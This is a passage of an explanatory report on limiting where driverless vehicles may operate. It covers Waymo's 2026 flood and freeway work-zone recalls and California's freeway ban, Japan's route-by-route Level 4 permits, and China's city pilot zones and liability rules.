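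The falling rate is good evidence that widening has not made the fleet more dangerous on average. It is weak evidence about the rarest conditions, because nearly all the miles are driven in familiar ones. In the invented example above, a developer could halve the crash rate on dry streets and lower its overall rate from 1.67 to 1.22 crashes per million miles while its cars still crashed 50 times per million miles in work zones. Keeping cars off the roads works when the danger is forecast, as the storms were, but not when a dangerous street looks normal.

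One of those occurred in Denver within weeks, when a Waymo drove into a farmers' market because it had treated a road-closure sign, which someone had moved, as the edge of the road. Other Waymos drove into active paving works, including wet asphalt. A city official said Waymo adjusted the timing of its closures after the market incident. That keeps its cars away from the market but doesn't improve how they interpret moved signs.

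## Narrowing the domain after failures

When a driverless fleet keeps making the same mistake, its operator or a regulator can bar it from driving in the conditions where the mistake happens and let the rest of the service continue. In 2026, Waymo's cars could no longer drive on flood-prone roads in bad weather, and later could not use any freeways, but they kept carrying passengers on city streets.

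After a failure, a company often withdraws its cars from a much wider set of conditions than the one that caused the trouble. A car that can't reliably recognise closed lanes can't be made to avoid them, but it can avoid freeways because its map shows where they are. The company accepts the wider limit because the cars can reliably check it, although it rules out many miles they could drive safely.

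A regulator's restriction reduces the approved domain, so the company cannot reverse it without the regulator's consent.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio. According to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fault was in how the software responded to the water it had detected.

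Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It called this a change to the "approved scope of operation", which seems to mean a scope that Waymo itself approves, since the company made the change without waiting for a regulator.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on the formal recall later, on 24 April, and the company filed the report on 6 May. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, but nobody had to take a car to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already applied the restriction.

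NHTSA accepted the restriction only as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. The restriction doesn't correct the software's error, so a car may still drive into deep water at a time or place the restriction doesn't cover. About a month later, a Waymo stopped in floodwater in Atlanta and the company suspended service throughout the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. Its earlier restriction had covered only certain roads in certain weather.

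### Freeway work zones, April to July

Waymo began carrying riders on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Over the following year its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
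| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo stops freeway driving, recalls 3,871 systems and updates the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo narrows the scope of operation on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Waymo adds restrictions, and California bars its driverless cars from freeways |

Waymo described the first two rounds in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into work zones that road authorities had planned in advance. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after the company improved the cars' awareness of closures.

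The Bay Area cars instead drove between the cones that separated the open lane from the closed one, either because they did not recognise the work zone or because the software gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that in May his car sped up after passing construction signs and that police chased it.

On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again, ending freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, where Waymo had started offering them that month. Street service continued, although trips might take longer, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. On 8 June the Safety Board decided on a recall, which covered only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a person.

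The remedy included new software that improved the recognition of work zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, and every driverless vehicle had it by 29 June.

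Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. But *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) dates the return to 29 July, as does Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), which names Phoenix as the first city. Both dates could be right if Waymo first sent out a few cars without paying riders and readmitted the public a month later. Neither the filing nor the press reports explain the gap.

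### October and November

Waymo extended freeway rides to Austin in September. From 1 October its cars were again entering closed lanes, according to Rivers's (2026) report on the next recall filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A report on the same filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, explains that the cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

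On 6 November Waymo narrowed its cars' scope of operation to make them less likely to enter closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes marked with cones. The narrowing failed because Waymo had tried to exclude the dangerous closures and leave the rest of the freeway network open, but some closures remained within the scope.

On 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police cars slow or stop all lanes so that crews can work ahead. The Waymo drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

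California's DMV cited that incident and three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Most reports date the Burlingame entries to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, put them in the previous week, which would fit the three entries Waymo reported for 9 November.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts Waymo's permits for both commercial deployment and driverless testing. The order has no end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect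 and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV reviews whether they may return to freeways.

Waymo announced on 17 November that it had also stopped driverless freeway trips outside California. The pause may have begun earlier, since all 4,488 vehicles in the new recall had an interim restriction by 11 November, according to Tiền Phong. California ordered the withdrawal there, but Waymo itself chose to stop the trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin and can resume them.

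Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one remedied by a software update and the other by narrowing the domain. One dealt with police directing traffic by hand. In May a Waymo car had stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing cars, driven on and collided with another vehicle. Waymo had completed a software update for this on 6 November. The other recall, numbered 26E086, dealt with closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no repair for this problem, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

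Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026) that Waymo had already sent out an update for the problems behind the ban. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported on 20 November that the finished update covered hand signals, while the remedy for closed lanes was still in development. Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on the closed-lane remedy on 30 November.

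### California's rules of April 2026

In October 2023 the DMV had responded to the Cruise collision by suspending the company's driverless permits. Waymo kept its permits but lost access to one type of road. Rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 provide for this kind of order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists fleet size, location, speed and weather among the things the DMV may limit when public safety requires it. Limits on location, speed and weather narrow the operational design domain, whereas a cap on fleet size reduces how often a fault can appear.

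The rules also let police issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car with no driver to ticket commits a moving violation. A notice alone does not change where the cars may go, but it gives the DMV a record from outside the company that it can use to decide whether to restrict a permit.

Such records matter because the California DMV has moved some of its checks to after it grants a permit. After companies objected to the burden, it dropped a plan to make operators of driverless lorries submit every route and local road they would use. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said it would rely on safety cases, regular data and its power to request information about particular incidents.

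It also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, because many of those interventions were precautionary. Companies now report cases in which the driver had to take over because a fault prevented the system from driving reliably. Other required data include immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These reports could miss the freeway problem, because a car can drive down a closed lane without breaking down, stopping or braking hard. The DMV would be more likely to learn of such an incident from police, road crews or passengers.

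Local emergency officials can now narrow the domain for a few hours. They send companies an electronic message that marks out an area, such as the streets around a fire, and says how long automated vehicles must stay away. Officials can extend this period. Within two minutes of receiving the message, a company must order its cars to leave or avoid the area. If cars enter anyway, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, depending on the circumstances.

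The company has two minutes to give the order, but a car in heavy traffic may take much longer to leave the zone. The order doesn't help a car that is already stuck, as one was on Grant Avenue during the San Francisco power cut. Emergency zones are also meant for incidents, so they are unlikely to help a crew repairing a freeway on an ordinary night, and that crew depends on the cars to recognise its cones.

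### No collisions and an imminent hazard

In response to the order, Waymo said its encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It said the same of all 11 entries covered by the new closed-lane recall. The DMV based its finding on repeated entries into places with people and machinery, which continued after a restriction and a set of corrections. The company's statement and the state's finding can both be correct, because the finding concerns what could happen in a future entry.

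Eleven entries are also too few to show that an entry is safe. If each one carried the same independent risk, 11 without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. Three of the entries happened on one day, so they were not independent, and the real assurance is weaker. But the record contains no sign that collisions are common, and the DMV's phrase does not indicate how likely one is.

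The people most at risk did not choose to ride in the car. Road workers behind a line of cones rely on drivers to stay on the other side, and hardly anyone hit at freeway speed escapes death or serious injury. A low average crash rate for the whole fleet does not show that these workers are safe.

Closing the freeways also has drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* pointed out that it changes the routes, length and price of trips in a state like California. It also moves more driving onto surface streets, where human drivers have more fatal crashes per mile. Whether the ban lowers total risk depends on Waymo's own crash rates on each kind of road. But Waymo has a good record on surface streets and an unsolved fault on freeways, so the ban is reasonable until the company fixes the fault.

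Freeways leave less time to correct a mistake. Hawkins mentioned speed and the delay in contacting remote staff. At 70 mph (113 km/h) a car travels about 16 m in half a second, so a remote assistant's advice can arrive too late. A worse problem is that nothing prompts a car to request help when it has mistaken a closed lane for an open one. The car has left its operational design domain without detecting it, and adding remote staff does not help unless something else alerts them.

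### Why the June fix did not hold

Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The June software may have helped despite the similar counts, because the fleet had grown, freeway rides had reached Austin, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. To judge the fix, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly, and the recall report of June and July does not give that number.

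Twelve of the 13 entries in April and May happened on two days, probably because the cars share software. A month without entries may therefore mean only that the fleet did not encounter the kind of closure it handles badly. The mistake also changed from round to round. Better information about planned closures dealt with the ramps in Phoenix, but in May the cars drove between cones, and in the autumn they misread closures marked by vehicles as well as cones.

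To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct encounters in a row across many layouts, by the rule used for crash-free miles. Its cars could collect these with a person at the wheel, which is how Waymo says it is continuing its freeway tests. If a car enters a closure during such a test, the driver should steer it away. If a developer instead relies on public rides to reveal the remaining errors, the road crew has to get the car out.

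NHTSA is examining another Waymo repair for the same reason. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 the agency opened a query into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Narrowing the domain would be much harder here than excluding freeways, which a city service can do without. To avoid school buses, Waymo would have to keep its cars off many residential streets at the start and end of every school day.

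## Japan's permits for driverless operation

In Japan, a Level 4 operator gets authority for a stated route at stated times and needs new approval before it adds another street. China's pilot cities also grant authority place by place, whereas California approved a large part of the state for Waymo.

A driverless service in Japan needs two approvals under separate laws. The transport ministry approves the vehicle's automated equipment and the conditions in which it may run. The prefecture's public safety commission, a civilian body that oversees the local police, then permits a particular operation with that vehicle. A service that charges passengers also needs a licence or registration under a third law, the Road Transport Act.

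### What each gate checks

The first requirement comes from the Road Transport Vehicle Act, which sets technical standards for vehicles and their equipment, including automated driving equipment, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's guide *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025). The ministry also issues a document listing the vehicle's operating conditions, which are in effect its approved operational design domain.

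The second requirement comes from an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023. A police notice, Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), explains the reasoning. Japanese traffic law places many duties on the driver. A Level 3 user still counts as a driver, so those duties could stay with the user. A Level 4 vehicle has no driver, and its equipment replaces only the work of driving, so it cannot help an injured person, for example. The police also thought that the vehicle could not yet respond on its own to an approaching ambulance or to an officer directing traffic, the situation behind one of Waymo's November recalls.

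The law therefore splits the driver's duties. The approved equipment performs those a machine can handle, and the permit holder must arrange for people to do the equivalent of the rest.

The permit covers what the Act calls "specified automated operation". The vehicle must be able to stop by itself, immediately and safely, if it becomes defective or leaves its operating conditions. If anyone has the job of working the controls as traffic requires, the trip counts as ordinary driving, even if that person is in an office elsewhere or never touches the controls. A test with a safety driver is therefore ordinary driving.

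### The operating plan

An applicant must describe the operation in a plan. The National Police Agency's *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024) and the Kagoshima notice give examples of entries that are too vague.

| Entry | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Route | "From A to B" | A line on a map |
| Days and hours | "Daytime" | A timetable, such as one round trip an hour from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays |
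| Weather | "No bad weather" | No rain or fog so heavy that the system cannot detect surrounding traffic |
| Load | "Luggage" | The goods carried, or the expected passengers, such as residents and tourists |

The plan must also fit the conditions the ministry set when it approved the vehicle. If the approval covers only roads with a guide wire, the plan cannot include a street without one.

The weather entry is much looser than the others. It depends on what the vehicle can detect and has none of the measurable limits that ISO 34503 calls for, so it is hard to check.

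The commission judges the plan by five criteria. The vehicle must have Level 4 equipment, and the operation must stay within the approved conditions. The commission must ask the transport minister, or the ministry's regional office, about both. Staff must be able to carry out their duties. The operation must not seriously obstruct other traffic, for example through frequent emergency stops or long waits for someone to fetch a stopped vehicle. Finally, the service must carry people or goods and benefit local residents, since they will have to put up with some obstruction.

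On the last criterion, the commission must consult the mayor of every municipality along the route. It weighs any mayor's objection with other considerations and may still grant the permit. This consultation gives Japanese mayors more influence than city officials have in Denver.

Permits have no expiry date. The commission publishes the route, hours and weather limits so that people can choose another road. A permit holder can replace a vehicle by notifying the commission, but the commission must decide again, using the same criteria and consultations, before the holder can change the route or the number of vehicles. An operator whose route crosses a prefectural border needs a permit from each prefecture's commission.

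### The chief supervisor

Every operation needs a chief supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or works at a remote monitoring site. A remote site must receive continuous live video from all around the vehicle and inside it, along with sound and the vehicle's position. The supervisor must be able to talk to people in and near the vehicle. The supervisor need not keep all the video on screen, so one person can oversee several vehicles at once.

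If the monitoring equipment stops working properly, the supervisor must end the automated operation immediately. J3016 has no such requirement for Level 4. Under the Japanese rule, a mobile network failure like the one reported near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July would require supervisors to stop every vehicle they could no longer monitor.

After the vehicle stops, the supervisor checks whether the police have given an order, whether an emergency vehicle needs to pass, and whether the stopped vehicle is parked illegally or is on a level crossing or motorway. The plan must state who will move the vehicle, where they wait and how they will reach it. After a crash, a remote supervisor calls the fire service, sends a responder to the scene and reports to the police, while a supervisor on board must help the injured.

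The law sets no maximum time for a responder to arrive, but Kagoshima Prefectural Police tell reviewers to check the travel time from the standby base to any point on the route. San Francisco found this kind of planning lacking when stalled robotaxis blocked its streets. But under the guidance, applicants do not have to show that they could cope with many vehicles stopping at once.

### Suspension, withdrawal and criminal liability

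If a permit holder or its staff break the rules, the commission can order corrective measures, suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it. Revocation bars the company, and any directors who were in office when the problem arose, from holding a permit anywhere in Japan for five years. The commission can also add or change permit conditions if the roads or traffic change.

After a crash or a breach, the local police chief may provisionally suspend the permit without a prior hearing if there is an urgent need to prevent danger. The suspension can last up to 30 days from the event. Within five days of the suspension, the holder must get a chance to respond.

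A crash alone is not grounds for revoking a permit. The Kagoshima notice requires a provisional suspension if the vehicle's behaviour appears to have caused the crash, and rules out suspension if, for example, another car clearly ran into it at a red light. If the cause is unclear, the police advise the operator to stop operating until it is established.

If a software error makes a vehicle exceed the speed limit, there may be nobody to punish, because no person committed the act. But someone who knew about the error and neglected to fix it could be prosecuted. If a crash kills or injures someone, an operator, supervisor or developer whose carelessness caused it could be charged with professional negligence.

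### Eiheiji, the first permit

The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture. Its carts cover about 2 km of a cycle and pedestrian path on the bed of a closed railway. The transport ministry's release *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023) describes them as Yamaha electric carts that AIST, a public research institute, converted to follow a buried wire at 12 km/h. With half a second to react and braking of 5 m/s², a cart can stop from that speed in about 3 m.

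The service had been running for more than two years with someone available to take over. According to the transport ministry's *福井県永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要*, a trial began in December 2020 with one remote operator for three carts, an attendant in the back seat and an adult fare of 100 yen. The carts' path crosses public roads at at least 12 points. The service closed in January and February.

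Japan's transport ministry approved the Eiheiji carts at Level 3 in March 2021. The conditions, listed in *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*, ruled out automated driving at night, on ice, in dense fog, and in rain or snow heavy enough to hide pedestrians. They also required the path to be clear of emergency vehicles. The 2023 approval at Level 4 kept the guide wire and the speed of 12 km/h.

The remaining steps took 52 days, as the transport ministry's *国内初！運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023) records.

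| Date in 2023 | Step | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | The ministry's regional bureau approves the carts at Level 4 | Road Transport Vehicle Act |
| 2 May | Its Fukui office registers the operator, ZEN Connect, to carry paying passengers | Road Transport Act |
| 11 May | Fukui's public safety commission permits the operation | Road Traffic Act |
| 21 May | Service begins without a driver | |

On 29 October a cart carrying four passengers hit a bicycle parked beside the path. AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* reported that nobody on board was hurt and that the service stopped. Investigators found that the image-recognition software had been trained on too few images of riderless bicycles. Developers retrained it, and the carts returned to service in March 2024.

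Neither approval stage had caught the fault. The operating conditions covered weather, speed and the state of the path, and they could not realistically have excluded bicycles because the route was a cycle path.

### Services and targets in late 2026

The government wanted local driverless services in about 50 places by fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026, and in at least 100 by fiscal 2027. The transport ministry's *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024) gives these targets and says that reviews had been taking about 11 months. To shorten them, the ministry and the police planned to reuse results from earlier reviews, hold site inspections online and publish clearer application forms.

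The number of permits in force in late 2026 is hard to establish because each commission publishes its own permits and is required to report only sanctions to the National Public Safety Commission. It is therefore also unclear whether Japan met its first target.

The services that have started or are in preparation mostly follow fixed routes. In Kashiwa, near Tokyo, a university shuttle bus began Level 4 service on 13 January 2026 at up to 40 km/h. It runs at Level 4 for 700 m, and a crew member still sits in the driver's seat (Moriwaki, 2026, *レベル4自動運転バス、千葉県柏市で営業運行開始…東大キャンパスへのシャトルバスに*). The crew member is presumably the chief supervisor, since the permit would not cover a trip with a person assigned to drive.

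Many other projects are still at Level 2. In Komatsu, a bus with no passengers scraped a kerb in May 2026 while its driver was supervising. Komatsu City published its account, *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026), 11 weeks later, after staff had analysed the logs, inspected the steering and re-enacted the contact at the site. A replacement bus ran in the meantime.

Fukui City planned a four-week trial of one bus on a 6.1 km loop in autumn 2026 and hopes to reach Level 4 in fiscal 2027. The city's *ふくい自動運転導入プロジェクト* lists this year's budget as 82 million yen. According to HeadTopics' *日産、横浜・神戸・多摩で自動運転実証を拡大し遠隔監視も検証*, Nissan is testing in Yokohama and Kobe, plans to start in Tama in February 2027, and is trying out a single remote site to monitor the first two cities.

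T2, a haulage company, plans to run Level 4 lorries on about 500 km of motorway between Ayase and Kobe. In March 2026 one of its lorries drove the route at Level 2 without the driver having to steer. ASCII's *T2、高速道路における自動運転トラックの無人/有人運転を切り替える拠点「トランスゲート」を設置* reports that T2 has built sites at each end where drivers will board or leave the Level 4 lorries. T2 would need a permit from every prefecture on the route, including Kanagawa, Shizuoka, Aichi and Hyogo.

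### Robotaxis in Tokyo

Waymo plans to start a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 with the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. The Straits Times' *Waymo, Japanese partners target driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027* reports that they will begin with a small fleet and expand to about 100 cars, subject to approval. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, promised an unmanned service for the public "from day one". The partners have been testing in seven wards since 2025 with Nihon Kotsu drivers on board, according to Tokyo Weekender's *Tokyo Could See Fully Driverless Robotaxis by 2027*.

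Toyota announced on 30 October that it would launch driverless taxis with Waymo in 2027, using bZ4X electric cars from its Takaoka plant. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) calls these Japan's first, but the GO partnership claims the same for its own service. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, describes the 2027 stage as field tests, so the date for paying passengers may be less firm. Nissan, Uber and Wayve plan a pilot by the end of 2026, but El Comercio's *El primer servicio de robotaxis de Japón llegará a Tokio en 2027* gives no date for a commercial service.

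Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles to operate with a permit and without a person in the driver's seat since April 2023, and Eiheiji's carts have carried passengers without a driver. However, the Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* says that Japan requires a person in the driver's seat at any level of automation. This may describe testing before a company has its permit, when the person supervising a test car counts as its driver.

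### One route at a time

Approving each route separately lets officials compare a vehicle's operational design domain with the place where it will run. They can ask whether a stalled bus would block the only road to a hospital, and how long a responder would take to reach the bus. If they misjudge, the consequences are limited to a short stretch of road, as in Eiheiji, where the damage was to one service on a bicycle path rather than to a fleet of thousands.

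But results from places like Eiheiji are of limited use elsewhere, because a cart that follows a wire past pedestrians at 12 km/h provides almost no evidence about a bus in mixed traffic. In 2022 a government working group heard that Eiheiji's very restricted domain would not be enough for wider adoption, according to the industry ministry's *令和４年度自動走行ビジネス検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装 WG* (2022).

The reviews are only part of the delay. Eiheiji had run a trial service for more than two years before its approvals, which took 52 days, and Fukui has set aside a year to test the technology, train staff and win over residents. Shorter reviews would help, but most of that work would remain.

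The complaint that the system is slow to scale is stronger for robotaxis, because the model plan, with its timetable and mapped route, suits a bus. A taxi company might be able to list every street in a district as its route, but it would need a new decision whenever it added streets or cars. A service covering the seven wards where Waymo has tested would also require consultation with seven ward mayors. How much these requirements slow expansion will depend on whether Tokyo's commission approves whole districts and larger fleets in one step.

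On 19 November 2026 the transport ministry opened a consultation, due to close on 19 December, on safety standards for vehicles with no driver's seat. The proposal would create a category for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h unless the automated system is driving, with separate classes for those that carry people and those that do not, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026). Because the proposal changes only the vehicle standards, an operator of such a vehicle would still need the commission's permit for its route.

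## China's city-by-city pilot zones

In China, national ministries decide which vehicle models may use automated driving beyond the testing stage. Cities choose which roads to open, and they license companies to test vehicles and carry passengers on them. A company needs both national and city approval to run a full commercial service.

Chinese cities allowed road tests before the national government set rules for them. Shanghai opened public roads to tests and issued test plates in March 2018, according to the city's report, *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2022年度）* (2023). In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the ministries of public security and transport set common procedures for road tests and trial services. The industry newspaper 中国电子报 reported that by the end of 2023, Chinese cities had opened more than 22,000 km of roads and issued over 5,200 licences, and vehicles had covered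 88 million km in tests.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, summarises the national rules and those of more than a dozen cities and provinces. Its compiler used language models to help prepare it and warns that it is not authoritative.

### Level 3 cars on named roads

In November 2023 four ministries invited carmakers to apply for pilots with production-ready Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that a carmaker must apply jointly with a "user entity", the company that operates the cars. The model first needs national approval, and can then drive only in limited areas with a safety officer in the driver's seat. The user entity must monitor the cars, manage the safety staff and take on duties relating to crash liability. The ministries admitted nine carmakers, including BYD, Changan and Nio, in June 2024, according to AutoTechInsight's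 *Mainland China grants approvals to nine automakers for public trials*.

MIIT approved the first two models on 15 December 2025. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 listed their limits.

| | Changan Deepal SL03 | Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Roads | Named roads, including the Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue | Named motorways, including the Beijing–Taipei, Airport North and Daxing Airport routes |
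| Traffic | Congestion only | No congestion requirement |
| Lane | Single lane | Single lane |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |

In Chongqing, a car may drive itself only on roads covered by both its national approval and the city's list of pilot roads. The city's notice (2024) opened ten urban roads totalling 36.57 km and seven expressways totalling 88.94 km, including a route to the airport's Terminal 3. The Deepal's national approval covers only motorways and urban expressways, so it may not drive itself on the ten urban roads.

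In both pilots, operating companies, not private buyers, run the cars, and both began on a very small scale. On 23 December Beijing issued the country's first dedicated Level 3 plates, to three Arcfox cars (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025)). Changan said more than 5 million km of road tests supported its application (Leggett, *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China* (2025)). The company expects to widen the feature's scope through software updates as policy changes (Yicai Global, *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*). This suggests that the present limits are partly legal, not only technical.

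China also defines the limits more broadly than J3016. Its national standard of February 2025 uses the term "design operating condition", which covers the operational design domain plus the state of the vehicle, the user and the passengers. A Level 3 car whose user has fallen asleep could therefore be outside its design operating condition even on a dry, approved motorway.

National rules began to catch up with the city pilots in 2026. On 30 July the government issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that the standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and a Level 3 car to monitor whether its user can take over. Inspectors will review the maker's safety evidence and confirm it with tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Chongqing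 published rules in May 2026 for testing Level 3 and higher systems on motorways.

### From a safety driver to paid driverless rides

A robotaxi company usually starts with road tests, with a safety officer in the car. Next it carries passengers or goods in trial demonstrations, and finally it applies to charge for rides. It then goes through similar stages with the driver's seat empty. Beijing requires a safety evaluation between the demonstrations and the road pilot, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Passes Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2025).

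Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, set detailed thresholds in rules that took effect on 28 May 2026.

| Permission sought | Evidence required first |
|---|---|
| Paid pilot, general rule | Company: 30,000 km of demonstrations or paid pilots anywhere in China, or 10,000 km of automated demonstrations in Pingshan. Each car: 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated demonstrations on the proposed routes or areas |
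| Activities with the driver's seat empty | 15,000 km of road tests in Pingshan with the same vehicle configuration, which up to five matching cars may share |
| Driverless demonstration | 8,000 km of driverless road tests |
| Paid driverless pilot | Each car: 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstrations |

Pingshan also sets conditions on crashes and traffic violations. Jiangmen, another city in Guangdong province, has a similar rule for moving from testing to demonstration. A car must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km on the proposed roads without a disqualifying violation or a crash for which its side is responsible.

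These distances are short. A car averaging 25 km/h reaches 1,000 km in 40 hours, so it can qualify within a week and the 240-hour option hardly matters. By the rule used for crash-free miles, driving 15,000 km without a crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below 200 per million km. California requires at least 100,000 test miles (161,000 km) before driverless commercial service. Meeting Pingshan's thresholds can show that a car handles the district's ordinary roads, but the thresholds are far too low to show that it is safer than a human driver.

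Jiangmen requires more of a company that wants to charge for driverless rides. The company must have 20 licensed or registered vehicles in China and have completed 200,000 km of road tests and 100,000 km of demonstrations. For a passenger service, it must also have already carried 10,000 people. The city therefore learns more about the company, although most of this experience may come from elsewhere.

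### Five places compared

| Place | Local law in force | Where cars drove in 2026 | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | August 2022, amended from July 2026 | Pony.ai's service area; Pingshan opened the whole district to applicants | Mileage thresholds for each step in Pingshan |
| Beijing | April 2025 | Pony.ai's service area; named motorways for the Level 3 Arcfox | Safety evaluation before a road pilot |
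| Wuhan | March 2025 | Baidu's 3,000 km² zone until 31 March; parts of the outer city from August | City standard for grading a road's safety risk before opening it |
| Shanghai's Pudong district | February 2023 | Pony.ai serves Shanghai | China's first local law specifically for driverless cars |
| Guangzhou | February 2025 | Pony.ai's service area | Law covers roadside and cloud systems as well as vehicles |

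Pilot zones usually require extra evidence for motorways. Pingshan asks for further technical tests, a risk assessment and at least 10 million yuan of liability cover per vehicle before motorway tests. Operating hours depend on the individual approval. Under Shanghai's rules of October 2026, for example, a car must stay within the roads, areas and time periods that officials have confirmed for it. If its data feed to the city's monitoring platform fails, the company must suspend the activity until it fixes the problem.

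Shanghai requires one remote safety officer for each car tested or demonstrated without a safety officer aboard, and may relax this to one for every three cars. At the looser ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents for a fleet of that size. The roles are not identical, but applying Shanghai's rule to a large commercial fleet would remove much of the labour saving. Shanghai also requires companies to send staff to a stranded car within 15 minutes of the failure.

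Commercial service in Shanghai also depends on the national ministries. The vehicle must appear in MIIT's national catalogue, and the operator needs ordinary transport licences, so a company can pass the city's tests and still be unable to open a commercial service.

### Who pays after a crash

Local laws differ on crash liability. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation made the driver pay when the automated car was at fault, or the owner or manager if a fully automated car had no driver. Whoever paid could claim the money back from the manufacturer if a defect had caused the crash. In Pudong, the company that runs the driverless car pays first and can recover the money from the system's developer or the carmaker. Beijing chose not to settle crash liability in its law, according to MLex's *Chinese capital expands autonomous vehicle use, defers liability decision* (2025).

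Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026, courts are to apply existing civil and traffic law, which lets a victim claim from the producer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Courts can also order companies to hand over complete driving records, which a victim would need to prove a defect. When MIIT approved the two Level 3 models, 鉅亨網 wrote that liability would move from the driver to the carmaker and its suppliers if the system was working within its design conditions, which goes further than the guidance.

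Jiaxing, a city near Shanghai, holds the vehicle's owner or manager responsible for traffic violations that the automated system causes. A draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law, published on 28 August 2026, would instead hold the manufacturer or importer responsible unless it could prove that the system was not to blame. If a robotaxi company bought its cars from a separate manufacturer, the robotaxi company would be fined under Jiaxing's current rule, and the manufacturer would be fined under the draft.

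### Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide

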